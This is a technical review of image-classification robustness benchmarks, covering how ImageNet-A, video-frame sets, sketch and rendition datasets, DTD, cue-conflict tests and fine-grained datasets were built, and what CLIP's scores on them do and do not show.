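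ImageNet-A contains only photographs that one kind of classifier gets wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, chose 200 ImageNet classes that nobody should confuse, so that mistaking a Persian cat for a candle counts but mixing up two breeds of terrier doesn't. They downloaded labeled pictures from Flickr, iNaturalist and DuckDuckGo, and ran ten crops of each through two versions of ResNet-50. They deleted a picture if either model classified any crop correctly or gave the right class more than 15% confidence. They then limited each type of mistake to 15 examples and finally picked clear pictures by hand.

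Very few photographs pass this selection process. For dragonflies, the team started with 81,413 photographs. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated mistakes left 1,452, and the team chose 80 of those. The full dataset has 7,500 images.

Models that weren't used in the filtering also misclassify these photographs. DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, scored about 2%, although ordinary classifiers get 90% or more on ImageNet's usual pictures of these classes. The team estimates human accuracy at about 90%. Many errors involve color, texture or background. For instance, classifiers associate snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds.

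Because of how the team selected the images, an ImageNet-A score mostly measures how far a model shares ResNet-50's weaknesses, rather than isolating any one visual property. A model with different weaknesses may do well on ImageNet-A and still fail on just as many photographs elsewhere.

### Neighboring video frames

Consecutive video frames look almost identical to people, but a classifier may label one correctly and the next one wrongly. *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2019) introduces two datasets to measure this, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. Later papers often call them ImageNet-Vid and Youtube-BB, after the video collections they come from. The researchers chose one "anchor" frame from each video and took up to ten frames on either side, about 0.3 seconds each way. Four expert reviewers then compared every neighboring frame with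 its anchor and threw out pairs with a wrong label or a visible change in motion, background or blur. They kept 81% of the pairs, which left 3,139 anchors with a median of 20 similar frames each.

Each dataset gives two scores. The pm-0 score is ordinary accuracy on the anchors. The pm-10 score counts an anchor as correct only if the model gets every similar frame right. Across 45 models, the median gap between pm-0 and the lower pm-10 score was 16 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 10 on YTBB-Robust. Training on video frames made models much more accurate but did not narrow the gap on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. A ResNet-50's pm-0 score there rose from 67.5% to 80.8%, and the gap stayed at 15 points.

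The pm-10 rule is strict. A model that misread 1% of frames at random would fail on about 18% of 20-frame groups. This standard is reasonable for a system that acts on every frame, but it exaggerates the problem for one that can average over a second of video.

Comparing ImageNet accuracy with pm-0 shows the effect of moving from photographs to video stills, while comparing pm-0 with pm-10 shows the effect of tiny changes. OpenAI averaged pm-0 and pm-10 in its summary of CLIP's results, so the summary doesn't separate the two effects.

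### Separating robustness from accuracy

More accurate models usually do better on all these datasets, so a high score on a shifted test set may only mean that a model is good in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. One model gets 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while another gets 90% and 76%. The second model is slightly better on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with five for the first.

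The size of the drop isn't a perfect measure either, because the expected drop depends on where a model starts. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each model with what is normal for its standard accuracy. They define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one, and β is the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same standard accuracy achieve. They estimate β by fitting a line to models trained on ImageNet without any special robustness method. The line is straight only after a logit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%:

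β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b), with logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

Here expit is the inverse of logit, and the fit determines w and b. Suppose the fit gave w = 1 and b = −0.6. Ordinary models with 80% standard accuracy would then get about 69% on the shifted set, and those with 90% would get about 83%. The model that scored 75% would have an effective robustness of about +6 points, and the one that scored 76% would have about −7.

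A training method can raise effective robustness just by making a model worse on the standard test set. To catch this, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f), where f′ is the model trained with the method and f is the same model trained without it. For example, models given adversarial training, which prepares them for deliberately misleading distortions, had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, meaning they lost less accuracy than other models with the same low standard accuracy. But among the ResNet-50 models, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the worst frames by 8.5 points on average, so it was still a poor choice.

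The study tested 204 models under 213 conditions, most of which were artificial distortions of various kinds and strengths. The table shows how well the line fits the natural shifts made of new photographs and video stills. An r² of 1 means that, among ordinary models, ImageNet accuracy perfectly predicts accuracy on the shifted test set.

| Dataset | Size | What differs from ImageNet | Fit (r²) |
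|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 images | A second round of collection | 1.00 |
| ObjectNet | 50,000 images, 113 shared classes | Background, rotation and viewpoint, in home photographs | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchors | 1,109 frames | Video stills | 0.95 |
| YTBB-Robust, anchors | 2,030 frames | Video stills, with classes that match ImageNet's poorly | 0.83 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 images, 200 classes | Only images that ResNet-50 gets wrong | No single line |

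Hardly any robustness method made models more accurate on new photographs than their ImageNet accuracy predicted. The main exception was training on far more data, which helped only a little. One model trained with 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6, but another trained on the same extra images showed no benefit. Robustness to image corruptions also barely predicted robustness on ImageNetV2 (a correlation of 0.24).

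The plot of ImageNet-A accuracy against ImageNet accuracy bends sharply at about 76%, ResNet-50's own ImageNet accuracy. Models below that point score close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, the accuracy of random guessing among 200 classes. Above it, each extra point on ImageNet brings at least eight on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues had to fit two lines and regard the bend as a product of the filtering. They conclude that images one model misclassifies aren't necessarily hard for later models.

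### CLIP's results in 2021

On the seven natural shifts, every zero-shot CLIP model was well above the line for ImageNet models. Their gap between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the shifted sets was up to 75% smaller than for ImageNet models.

An ordinary classifier that matches CLIP's 76.2% on ImageNet should score about 64.4% on ImageNetV2, according to the formula from Recht and colleagues. The best CLIP model scored 70.1%, almost six points higher.

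CLIP's advantage looks far larger on ImageNet-A, but the comparison is biased in its favor. CLIP's ImageNet accuracy is almost exactly ResNet-50's, and ordinary models at that level score close to zero on ImageNet-A because the dataset's makers removed every image that ResNet-50 classified correctly. Nearly all of CLIP's 77.2% therefore counts as effective robustness. CLIP clearly gets many images right that ResNet-50 gets wrong, but an average that includes ImageNet-A overstates how much more robust CLIP is on photographs in general.

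When OpenAI fitted a new classifier for CLIP on ImageNet's training set, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, which OpenAI equates with about three years of progress in the field. Its average accuracy across the seven shifted sets fell slightly, and its accuracy on sketches also fell.

| Dataset | Zero-shot CLIP, dataset's own class names | CLIP with ImageNet-fitted classifier | Change when both use ImageNet's classes |
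|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 85.4% | +9.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.1% | 75.9% | +5.8 |
| ObjectNet | 72.3% | 66.2% | −3.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.2% | 75.3% | −1.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 88.9% | 84.2% | −4.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.2% | 57.4% | −2.8 |
| ImageNet-Vid (pm-0 / pm-10) | 95.3% / 89.2% | 89.1% / 77.2% | Not significant |
| Youtube-BB (pm-0 / pm-10) | 95.2% / 88.5% | 68.7% / 63.1% | Not significant |

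ImageNetV2, which copies ImageNet's collection process, was the only shifted set on which accuracy improved. Most of what the classifier learned from ImageNet's training images seems to have been specific to pictures gathered that way. CLIP classifiers fitted to a few ImageNet images per class were more robust than ordinary models, but this advantage gradually shrank as the number of training images grew. With 16 images per class, the fitted classifier matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust.

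The last two rows of the table show a different effect, which comes from changing the label list. Youtube-BB uses broad classes such as "person", which ImageNet lacks. A classifier limited to ImageNet's labels has to count its predictions for baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver as "person", while zero-shot CLIP can use "person" as a label directly. This accounts for almost all of zero-shot CLIP's lead of more than 25 points on Youtube-BB, since the difference disappears when both versions use ImageNet's classes. Being able to change the label list is useful in practice, but it doesn't make a model better at recognizing unfamiliar images.

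Effective robustness doesn't show which model gets the most images right. The best ImageNet classifier in OpenAI's comparison, an EfficientNet trained with 300 million extra images, scored 88.3% on ImageNet. It scored 80.2% on ImageNetV2 and 84.9% on ImageNet-A, beating zero-shot CLIP on both. CLIP scored higher on the other five sets, including ObjectNet, where the EfficientNet scored 68.5%.

The share of ImageNet accuracy a model keeps under shift can mislead for the same reason. In *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) call a model robust if it scores at least 75% on ImageNet and keeps at least 90% of that under shift. CLIP qualified by keeping 93.8%, while the EfficientNet kept only 80.7%. But in their tests CLIP scored 75.5% on ImageNet and the EfficientNet 88.3%, so both averaged about 71% on the shifted images.

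### The choice of reference dataset

All these measures use ImageNet accuracy as the reference. Models trained on ImageNet have an advantage there that they lose on the shifted set. Zero-shot CLIP has no such advantage to lose, because ImageNet is already somewhat shifted for it. Part of CLIP's smaller drop may therefore reflect the choice of reference.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, tested this by changing the reference dataset. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned images, and used ImageNetV2 as the shifted set. They built a second reference dataset from held-out YFCC images whose captions contained ImageNet class names, using those names as labels. The CLIP models looked more robust when ImageNet was the reference,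 but the ImageNet models did when the reference was YFCC, so the advantage went each time to the models that had not trained on the reference data.

The same thing happened without any language training. Shi and colleagues compared ordinary classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, with CIFAR-10 as the reference. The ImageNet models had an effective robustness of 3.9 points on CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set with the same classes as CIFAR-10, and this advantage can't come from captions because the models weren't trained on any.

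Their remedy is to use one reference dataset for each source of training data and fit a plane instead of a line:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

Here x and y are a model's accuracies on the two reference datasets. Effective robustness is still the actual accuracy minus the predicted accuracy. To fit the plane, the team trained about a hundred models for each comparison, some on ImageNet, some on captioned images and some on mixtures. They tested the models on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but left out ImageNet-A because of its filtering.

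CLIP models trained on 15 million LAION pairs had an average effective robustness of 6.0 points with ImageNet as the only reference and 0.0 with both references. For the YFCC models, the average fell from 2.6 points to 0.8. In the LAION comparison, adding the second reference slightly improved an already good prediction on ImageNetV2 (r² rose from 0.992 to 0.999) and greatly improved a poor one on ImageNet-R (from 0.216 to 0.982). The plane fitted with both references also worked fairly well for CLIP models from other groups that were not used in the fit. For those trained on LAION data, average effective robustness dropped from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

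Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than standard classifiers once the comparison accounts for their training data. This conclusion is persuasive for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, because the test images and both reference datasets contain photographs of similar things. It is less clear for drawings. LAION contains many drawings, so accuracy on a LAION reference set partly measures accuracy on drawings, and correcting for it removes some of the ability that ImageNet-R is supposed to measure. The method also needs a sample of each model's training distribution, so it can't be applied to OpenAI's own CLIP, whose 75% figure started the debate.

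The two sides are partly answering different questions. CLIP does better on new kinds of photographs than an ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet score, but these experiments give little reason to think that contrastive training helps a model generalize further beyond its own training data. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) likewise take it as established that differences in robustness on ImageNet's shifted sets come mainly from differences in training data.

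### Using these sets on newer encoders

A small drop in accuracy from ImageNet to these sets is no longer impressive for encoders from 2025 and 2026. In an analysis by Feuer and colleagues, two large contrastive models from 2021, Google's ALIGN and BASIC, already kept 98% and 97% of their ImageNet accuracy under natural shift.

Many recent papers don't test a new encoder. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, the best test-time adaptation method reached 63.0% on the usual four ImageNet variants, using a mid-sized CLIP model from 2021. OpenAI's largest CLIP model averaged 74.1% on the same four sets that year without any adaptation. Results like these are useful for comparing methods but a poor guide to how well current encoders handle new photographs.

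Judging by how the five datasets were built, ObjectNet looks like the best choice for testing strong encoders. Its images are labeled by room, camera angle and rotation, so a tester can check whether one of two encoders with the same overall accuracy fails more often on upside-down objects. ImageNet-A can still separate models, but its images were chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, and few current encoders have much in common with that network. CLIP reached 95% on the video anchors in 2021, which leaves little room for improvement, though the worst-frame scores leave somewhat more. ImageNetV2 probably adds least, because it ranks models almost exactly as ImageNet does.

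## Sketches and textures

The other two natural shifts in OpenAI's tests, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, replace photographs with renditions. A line drawing keeps an object's outline but loses its color and surface detail, so it tests whether a model can recognize the object mostly by shape. The Describable Textures Dataset (DTD), which appears in most of the collections used to test CLIP, tests whether a model can classify images mostly by surface, since its textures fill the picture and there is usually no whole object to recognize.

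### Three collections of renditions

*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* built ImageNet-Sketch by downloading 100 pictures for each class, then deleting by hand those that were irrelevant or showed a similar but different class. If fewer than 50 remained, it added flipped and rotated copies to reach 50. Some classes therefore have fewer than 50 different drawings, and a model that fails on one drawing may fail on its copies too.

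Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, defined renditions more broadly for ImageNet-R. They searched mainly on Flickr, using words such as "cartoon", "embroidery", "origami", "tattoo" and "toy". Mechanical Turk workers picked out the correct matches, and graduate students checked them again. The dataset contains 30,000 images of 200 ImageNet classes. The team chose classes that people should not confuse with one another and that artists often depict, such as strawberries rather than radiators.

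ImageNet-R also includes drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so the two scores are not fully independent. Hendrycks and colleagues left out mirrored duplicates, pitch-black images and the whole "pirate ship" class, which had been collected incorrectly.

*Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced DomainNet for training models on several styles of image and adapting them to another style without labels. The dataset has the same 345 classes in each of six "domains". For five of these, the team searched the web for a class name plus a style, as in "aeroplane painting", and downloaded 1.2 million images. Twenty annotators spent about 2,500 hours filtering them, and the team kept the 423,500 images that two annotators had both accepted. The sixth domain, Quickdraw, contains doodles by players of the online game "Quick Draw!", 500 per class.

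The domains differ in size. *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021) lists 172,947 real images, 172,500 doodles, 72,266 paintings, 69,128 sketches, 51,605 infographics and 48,129 pieces of clipart. Other papers give totals between about 569,000 and 596,000, probably because they use different versions of the dataset.

| Dataset | Classes | Images | Content | Photographs to compare with |
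|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1,000 | About 50,000 | Black-and-white drawings | ImageNet |
| ImageNet-R | 200 | 30,000 | Many media, including toys and tattoos | ImageNet, same 200 classes |
| DomainNet | 345 | Almost 600,000 | Clipart, infographics, paintings, doodles, sketches and photographs | DomainNet's own "Real" domain |

### What a wrong answer can mean

In a 2019 test, AlexNet, an early convolutional network trained on ImageNet, classified only 12% of ImageNet-Sketch correctly. Some of its mistakes suggest that it relied on small patches of the image. It labeled an Afghan hound a mop with 74% confidence, probably because of the fur, and mistook a stethoscope for a hook.

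Other mistakes are harder to attribute to the model. One of the classes is "red wine", which is hard to identify without color. AlexNet labeled one red wine sketch "goblet", and the sketch does show part of a goblet. With 1,000 classes, many of them similar, some drawings probably don't contain enough information to identify the correct class.

Mistakes on ImageNet-R are easier to interpret because its classes are so distinct. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 misclassified 63.9% of the renditions but only 7.9% of ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes. These classes are easier than ImageNet's full 1,000, on which a ResNet-50 gets about 76% right instead of 92%. The best CLIP model scores 88.9% on ImageNet-R and 76.2% on ImageNet, but the ImageNet score covers all 1,000 classes, so the difference does not mean that the model recognizes renditions better than photographs.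 ImageNet-R's weakness is that it combines everything from graffiti to plush toys into one score, which can't show which media a model misclassifies most.

DomainNet lets researchers compare photographs with sketches of the same classes. A drop in accuracy from the Real domain to the Sketch domain probably reflects the change of style. A drop on the infographics may be due to the text and clutter around the object. Some Quickdraw doodles may be unrecognizable to anyone, since the annotators filtered only the images from the web.

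CLIP's score on drawings may also depend on how many similar drawings it has already seen. Hendrycks and colleagues raised this problem in 2020, before CLIP existed. They pointed out that pre-training on a billion Instagram pictures could improve a model's score on ImageNet-R, but that Instagram contains renditions. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K, a version of ImageNet with about ten times as many labeled images, lowered the error rate only from 63.9% to 62.8%.

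*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2023) reports a similar pattern for a CLIP model trained on LAION data. The model classified about 35% of sketches correctly when the training set contained nothing very similar, and up to 69% when it contained a duplicate. Sketches that are widely copied online may also be easier to recognize, so familiarity may not explain the whole difference.

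### Photographs among the drawings

The rendition datasets also contain some photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues checked this in a 2024 study by labeling 1,000 images from each of 12 test sets as natural, rendition or ambiguous, based on texture. Images with fine surface detail counted as natural, even high-quality computer renders, and images with flat or simplified surfaces counted as renditions. A tattoo on a clearly visible hand counted as ambiguous. They then trained classifiers on labeled LAION images and used them to estimate the mix in each full dataset.

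| Test set | Opposite domain, by hand | Ambiguous, by hand | Opposite domain, by classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 2.2% | 11.9% | 9.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 4.9% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| DomainNet Clipart | 4.8% | 1.9% | 8.3% |
| DomainNet Infograph | 13.4% | 14.6% | 11.2% |
| DomainNet Painting | 10.1% | 10.4% | 14.0% |
| DomainNet Quickdraw | 0% | 0% | 1.4% |
| DomainNet Sketch | 2.4% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
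| DomainNet Real | 11.1% | 5.3% | 7.6% |

"Opposite domain" means photographs in the first seven rows and renditions in the last.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that at least 5% of the images in ImageNet-R, and in each of DomainNet's Real, Clipart, Painting and Infograph parts, come from the opposite domain. The hand labels clearly support this for Real, Painting and Infograph and nearly support it for Clipart, but not for ImageNet-R, where the claim depends on the classifiers. At the settings used for these estimates, the classifiers were right only about 78% of the time when they called a LAION image natural or a rendition, so the hand count of 22 photographs in 1,000 ImageNet-R images is probably more accurate. Ambiguous images are a larger problem for ImageNet-R, which is unsurprising because it includes photographs of toys and sculptures.

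Test sets that mix renditions with photographs can inflate the scores of models that have seen few drawings. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a CLIP model on photographs alone, it averaged 22.0% on seven rendition test sets but only 17.8% on cleaned versions. The average for a model trained on the same number of random LAION images, including renditions, fell only from 40.7% to 39.6%. The first model seems to have owed part of its score to images that looked like photographs. However, the cleaning was strict. It reduced ImageNet-R from 30,000 images to 15,847, so it must have removed many genuine renditions too.

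This matters most for small differences between models. A two-point lead on DomainNet Painting could come entirely from the photographs and ambiguous images, which make up a fifth of the hand-labeled sample, but such images can't explain a gap as large as the ResNet-50's 56 points on ImageNet-R.

### Textures and the words for them

DTD's classes are 47 adjectives, such as "banded", "cobwebbed", "knitted" and "zigzagged". In *Describing Textures in the Wild*, Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2013) started from a list of 98 texture words compiled by psychologists. They dropped words like "corrugated", which describes a surface's shape more than its texture, and "messy", which need not correspond to anything visible. They also merged near-synonyms such as "coiled" and "spiraled".

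The team downloaded about 100,000 images from Google and Flickr by searching for the adjectives and related terms. Mechanical Turk workers removed images in which a texture didn't fill almost the whole frame and voted on the rest. The team then picked 120 images for each adjective, 5,640 in all. Each standard split divides them equally into training, validation and test sets.

Several adjectives can describe the same image. Marble can be veined, stratified and cracked at once. Cimpoi and colleagues therefore collected further labels for each image beyond the "key" adjective they had filed it under. They also note that such descriptions are subjective, unlike the name of a material. But CLIP studies usually treat DTD as a choice among 47 classes in which only the key adjective is correct. If CLIP labels a picture "cracked" and its key adjective is "veined", the answer counts as wrong even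 if most people would accept it.

This limits the score a model can reach. Suppose half the images fit two adjectives equally well and the rest fit only one. A model that always chose a fitting adjective, but picked at random when two fit, would score about 75%. The real share of such images may be quite different, but some of the errors on DTD are surely cases where the model chose a fitting adjective that was not the key one.

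The adjectives also cover only a small part of what people notice. *Describing Textures using Natural Language* (2020) asked five people to describe each DTD image in at least five words. Their descriptions also mentioned colors, materials and shapes, and included 655 different phrases common enough to use in tests. The paper left out the "freckled" and "potholed" classes because most of the images showed faces or roads. A model could do well on those two classes by recognizing the face or road and guessing the usual adjective.

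DTD is therefore largely a test of attribute words. Web captions are more likely to name an object than describe its surface, so the caption for a photograph of a leaf probably includes "leaf" but seldom "veined". CLIP's image encoder may capture the veins even if the model links them only weakly to the word. A low zero-shot score could therefore come from poor visual features or from a weak link between those features and the class names. A linear probe would help distinguish the two because it doesn't use the text encoder.

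The adjectives describe real properties of surfaces. Cimpoi and colleagues trained a classifier for each of the 47 adjectives and identified materials from the classifiers' outputs alone, with 64.6% accuracy on one standard material dataset and 53.1% on another. Some OOD detection studies ignore the adjectives and use DTD as a source of images that belong to none of ImageNet's classes.

### Setting shape against texture

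The cue-conflict test, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues designed in 2018, measures whether a model relies more on shape or texture when an image contains both. Drawings or textures alone can't show this. The team made the images with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface appearance of another, producing, for example, a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. The test has 1,280 images in 16 broad classes, but researchers leave out the 80 whose shape and texture belong to the same class.

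A model can answer with the shape's class, the texture's class or something else. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among those that match either cue:

shape bias = N(shape) / (N(shape) + N(texture))

Suppose one model chooses the shape for 57% of the images, the texture for 38% and a wrong class for 5%. Another chooses the shape for 30%, the texture for 20% and a wrong class for 50%. Both have a shape bias of 60%, although the second fails to recognize half the images. Shape bias should therefore be reported with the share of answers that match either cue.

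*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) summarizes early results in which people had a shape bias of 96% and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had 22%. This gap suggested that ImageNet classifiers fail on drawings because they rely on texture, which drawings remove.

Hendrycks and colleagues cut a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 58.5% by adding images repainted in artistic styles to its training data. Adding a combination of two other kinds of altered images cut it to 53.2%. But a larger network, ResNet-152, had an error of 58.7% without any special training images. Texture bias seems to be part of the problem, but these networks still got more than half the renditions wrong.

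*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives examples of a fault in the cue-conflict test. Style transfer can copy outlines as well as surface detail, so the "texture" may include recognizable parts of the second object's shape. A model that answers with the texture's class may therefore have recognized a shape.

Another problem is that the conflicting texture covers the whole picture, not just the object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background raised ordinary models' shape bias about as much as training on stylized images does. If shape bias measured only how well a model represents shape, it should have changed little. Part of a low shape bias may therefore reflect how much of the picture the texture covers.

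### Shape bias in CLIP

Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, ran the cue-conflict test on 84 zero-shot CLIP models, 44 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet and 127 other ImageNet models. The zero-shot CLIP models relied more on shape than the other two groups did. This held for both convolutional CLIP models and Vision Transformers, so architecture alone can't explain the difference.

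"Shape-biased" is relative here, since some CLIP models still choose texture more often than shape. The table gives the shape bias of two CLIP models before and after different kinds of fine-tuning. Tip-Adapter, a lightweight method, adapts CLIP using a few labeled images.

| Version | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 57.5% | 47.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet | 40.1% | 34.5% |
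| Contrastive fine-tuning on ImageNet | 56.1% | 44.8% |
| CoOp (learned prompt) | 54.9% | 47.2% |
| Tip-Adapter | 57.9% | 48.7% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet makes CLIP rely much more on texture. Contrastive fine-tuning, which keeps matching images with text, has only a small effect even though it uses the same images, so the images can't be the whole cause. Tu and colleagues suspect that matching images with text encourages the use of shape. This is plausible because captions name objects, and an object's shape usually varies less than its surface.

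*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) offers some support from models trained differently. Adding language guidance to ordinary classifier training made the models rely more on shape in a small cue-conflict test based on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

Tu and colleagues compared seven pairs of models fine-tuned at different resolutions. In every pair, the model fine-tuned on larger images relied more on texture, possibly because larger images preserve more surface detail. For one ViT-B/32, going from 224 to 384 pixels raised ImageNet accuracy from 83% to 85% but lowered shape bias from 45% to 33%. Model size has no consistent effect. Among models trained on the same 80 million image-text pairs from LAION, ViT-L/14 had a shape bias of 54%, nine points below the much smaller ViT-B/32.

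Cue-conflict images are artificial, but Tu and colleagues also tested CLIP on ordinary photographs. They used ImageNet-X, which labels ImageNet's validation photographs by what is unusual about them. When an object's shape or texture was unusual, CLIP models were more accurate than would be expected of other models with the same overall accuracy. CLIP's advantage therefore includes texture as well as shape, and a higher shape bias doesn't have to mean weaker recognition of texture.

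### Whether prompts change what a model uses

Zero-shot CLIP's prompts only describe the classes and do not give instructions. Learning a better prompt with CoOp lowered shape bias by 2.6 points in one model and 0.1 points in the other. But CoOp was not designed to change shape bias, so templates written for that purpose might change it more.

Most work on steering models with prompts uses chat-style vision-language models, which pass the output of an image encoder, often CLIP's, to a large language model and answer in words. Gavrikov and colleagues (2024) gave such models the cue-conflict images with a list of 16 classes and a neutral question. The models' shape bias ranged from 53% to 74%, compared with about 60% for zero-shot CLIP ViT-L/14. When the models described the images freely, their average shape bias was about two points higher.

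The researchers conclude that chat-style models generally rely more on shape than their encoders do, but their own comparison is less clear. They compared 11 models with their encoders and found statistically significant differences in only four, two with more shape bias than their encoder and two with less. The encoder seems to determine much of a model's preference for shape or texture, and adding a language model can shift it either way.

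Prompting had a moderate effect on shape bias. The team wrote prompts such as "Identify the primary shape in the image" and had a language model search for better ones. Prompts alone could lower shape bias to 49% or raise it to 72% without much effect on accuracy. They often steered models toward texture more effectively than toward shape, and none brought models near the human shape bias of 96%.

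Newer models show the same limit on a related test. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested several recent families, including Qwen3.5, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 4, on seven kinds of conflict. None sets shape directly against texture, but the closest combines the coarse, blurry content of one picture with the fine detail of another. Fine detail includes sharp outlines as well as texture, so this test doesn't measure shape bias.

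| Observer | Chose coarse content, neutral prompt | Chose coarse content when told to | Chose fine detail when told to |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 79.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemma-4-12B | 44.1% | 56.5% | 66.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 60.4% | 67.5% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.8% | 63.1% | 58.2% |

The same models followed instructions almost perfectly when choosing between an object and a word written over it. Prompts to go by the word raised the share of answers that did so from as little as 7% to over 98%. The models can therefore follow such instructions, but not for every cue. Gavrikov and colleagues found that several of the cues for which prompting works poorly are hard to recover from the image encoder's output, so the language model has little information about them to use. Adding learned inputs to the encoder let them steer the choice between coarse and fine content much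 further than prompts did.

In robustness tests, rewording the prompt can't restore visual information that the encoder has not passed on. If an encoder captures little of a drawing's overall form, adding "a sketch of" to the class name will probably not help much.

### Reading the two scores together

Recent papers still report scores on both datasets for OpenAI's 2021 CLIP models. Huang and colleagues report about 46% on ImageNet-Sketch for ViT-B/16, and Yuan and colleagues report 44.4% on DTD for ViT-B/32. OpenAI's largest CLIP model scores higher on ImageNet-Sketch, at 60.2%.

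The two scores are similar but measure different things, even apart from the different encoders. Random guessing would get 0.1% on ImageNet-Sketch and 2.1% on DTD. A model's sketch score can also be compared with its ImageNet accuracy to measure loss of robustness, but DTD has no unshifted version to allow this. The 44.4% on DTD is therefore only zero-shot accuracy on a task with overlapping answers.

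A change in training could also raise one score and lower the other. The paper that introduced ImageNet-Sketch proposed training networks to ignore small local patterns, which raised AlexNet's accuracy on the sketches from 12.0% to 13.1%. It warns that the method can reduce accuracy where local patterns identify the class. Such patterns identify many of DTD's textures, so the method could lower the DTD score, and averaging it with the sketch score could hide both changes.

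## Fine-grained categories

Each fine-grained dataset covers one kind of thing, such as cars or flowers, and tests whether a model can identify the exact type. Most of the images are ordinary photographs, so their style differs little from ImageNet's. The datasets are difficult because the classes look alike and the model has to know a specific name for each one. For CLIP, they mainly test whether the pre-training data included enough captioned examples of each type.

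### What the datasets ask for

Stanford Cars sorts cars by make, model and year, so "Audi TTS Coupe 2012" and "Audi TT RS Coupe 2012" are separate classes. FGVC-Aircraft separates airplane variants such as the Boeing 737-300 and 737-400, which differ mainly in length. Food-101 separates beef carpaccio from beef tartare. Oxford-IIIT Pets covers cat and dog breeds, Flowers102 covers types of flower, and Birdsnap covers 500 bird species.

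Image style probably doesn't explain low scores on fine-grained benchmarks. In *Clipstral*, Tomasini, Baldassarre and colleagues (2026) tested 14 recent image-text models, including Mistral's new model of the same name. Google's TIPSv2-L correctly classified 85.1% of the images in Stanford Cars but only 9.8% of those in FGVC-Aircraft, although both datasets contain photographs of vehicles. ImageNet accuracy is also a poor predictor of fine-grained accuracy. A large Perception Encoder model scored 85.2% on ImageNet and 77.7% on FGVC-Aircraft, while a large SigLIP 2 model scored 84.0% and 54.5%.

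### CLIP's uneven results in 2021

CLIP's scores were just as uneven. Radford and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP with linear probes on an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. The probes were trained on each dataset's labeled images, while CLIP used only the class names.

| Dataset | Classes | Test images | Zero-shot CLIP against the ResNet-50 classifier, 2021 | Range across 14 models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
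| Stanford Cars | 196 | 8,041 | Over 20 points ahead | 73.7–95.8% |
| Food-101 | 101 | 25,250 | Over 20 points ahead | 84.8–96.7% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 37 | 3,669 | Much closer | 86.5–97.2% |
| Birdsnap | 500 | 2,149 | Much closer | Not tested |
| Flowers102 | 102 | 6,149 | Over 10 points behind | 60.7–91.4% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 100 | 3,333 | Over 10 points behind | 9.8–77.7% |

The 2026 figures are slightly inflated because Tomasini and colleagues took each model's best score on each dataset across four image sizes and three resizing methods.

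Radford and colleagues suspect that the spread in the 2021 results came from how much material on each subject CLIP's pre-training data and ImageNet contained. This fits the Pets result, since ImageNet includes over a hundred dog breeds. But the comparison changes both the image encoder and the source of the class information, so it can't show which one limited CLIP's accuracy.

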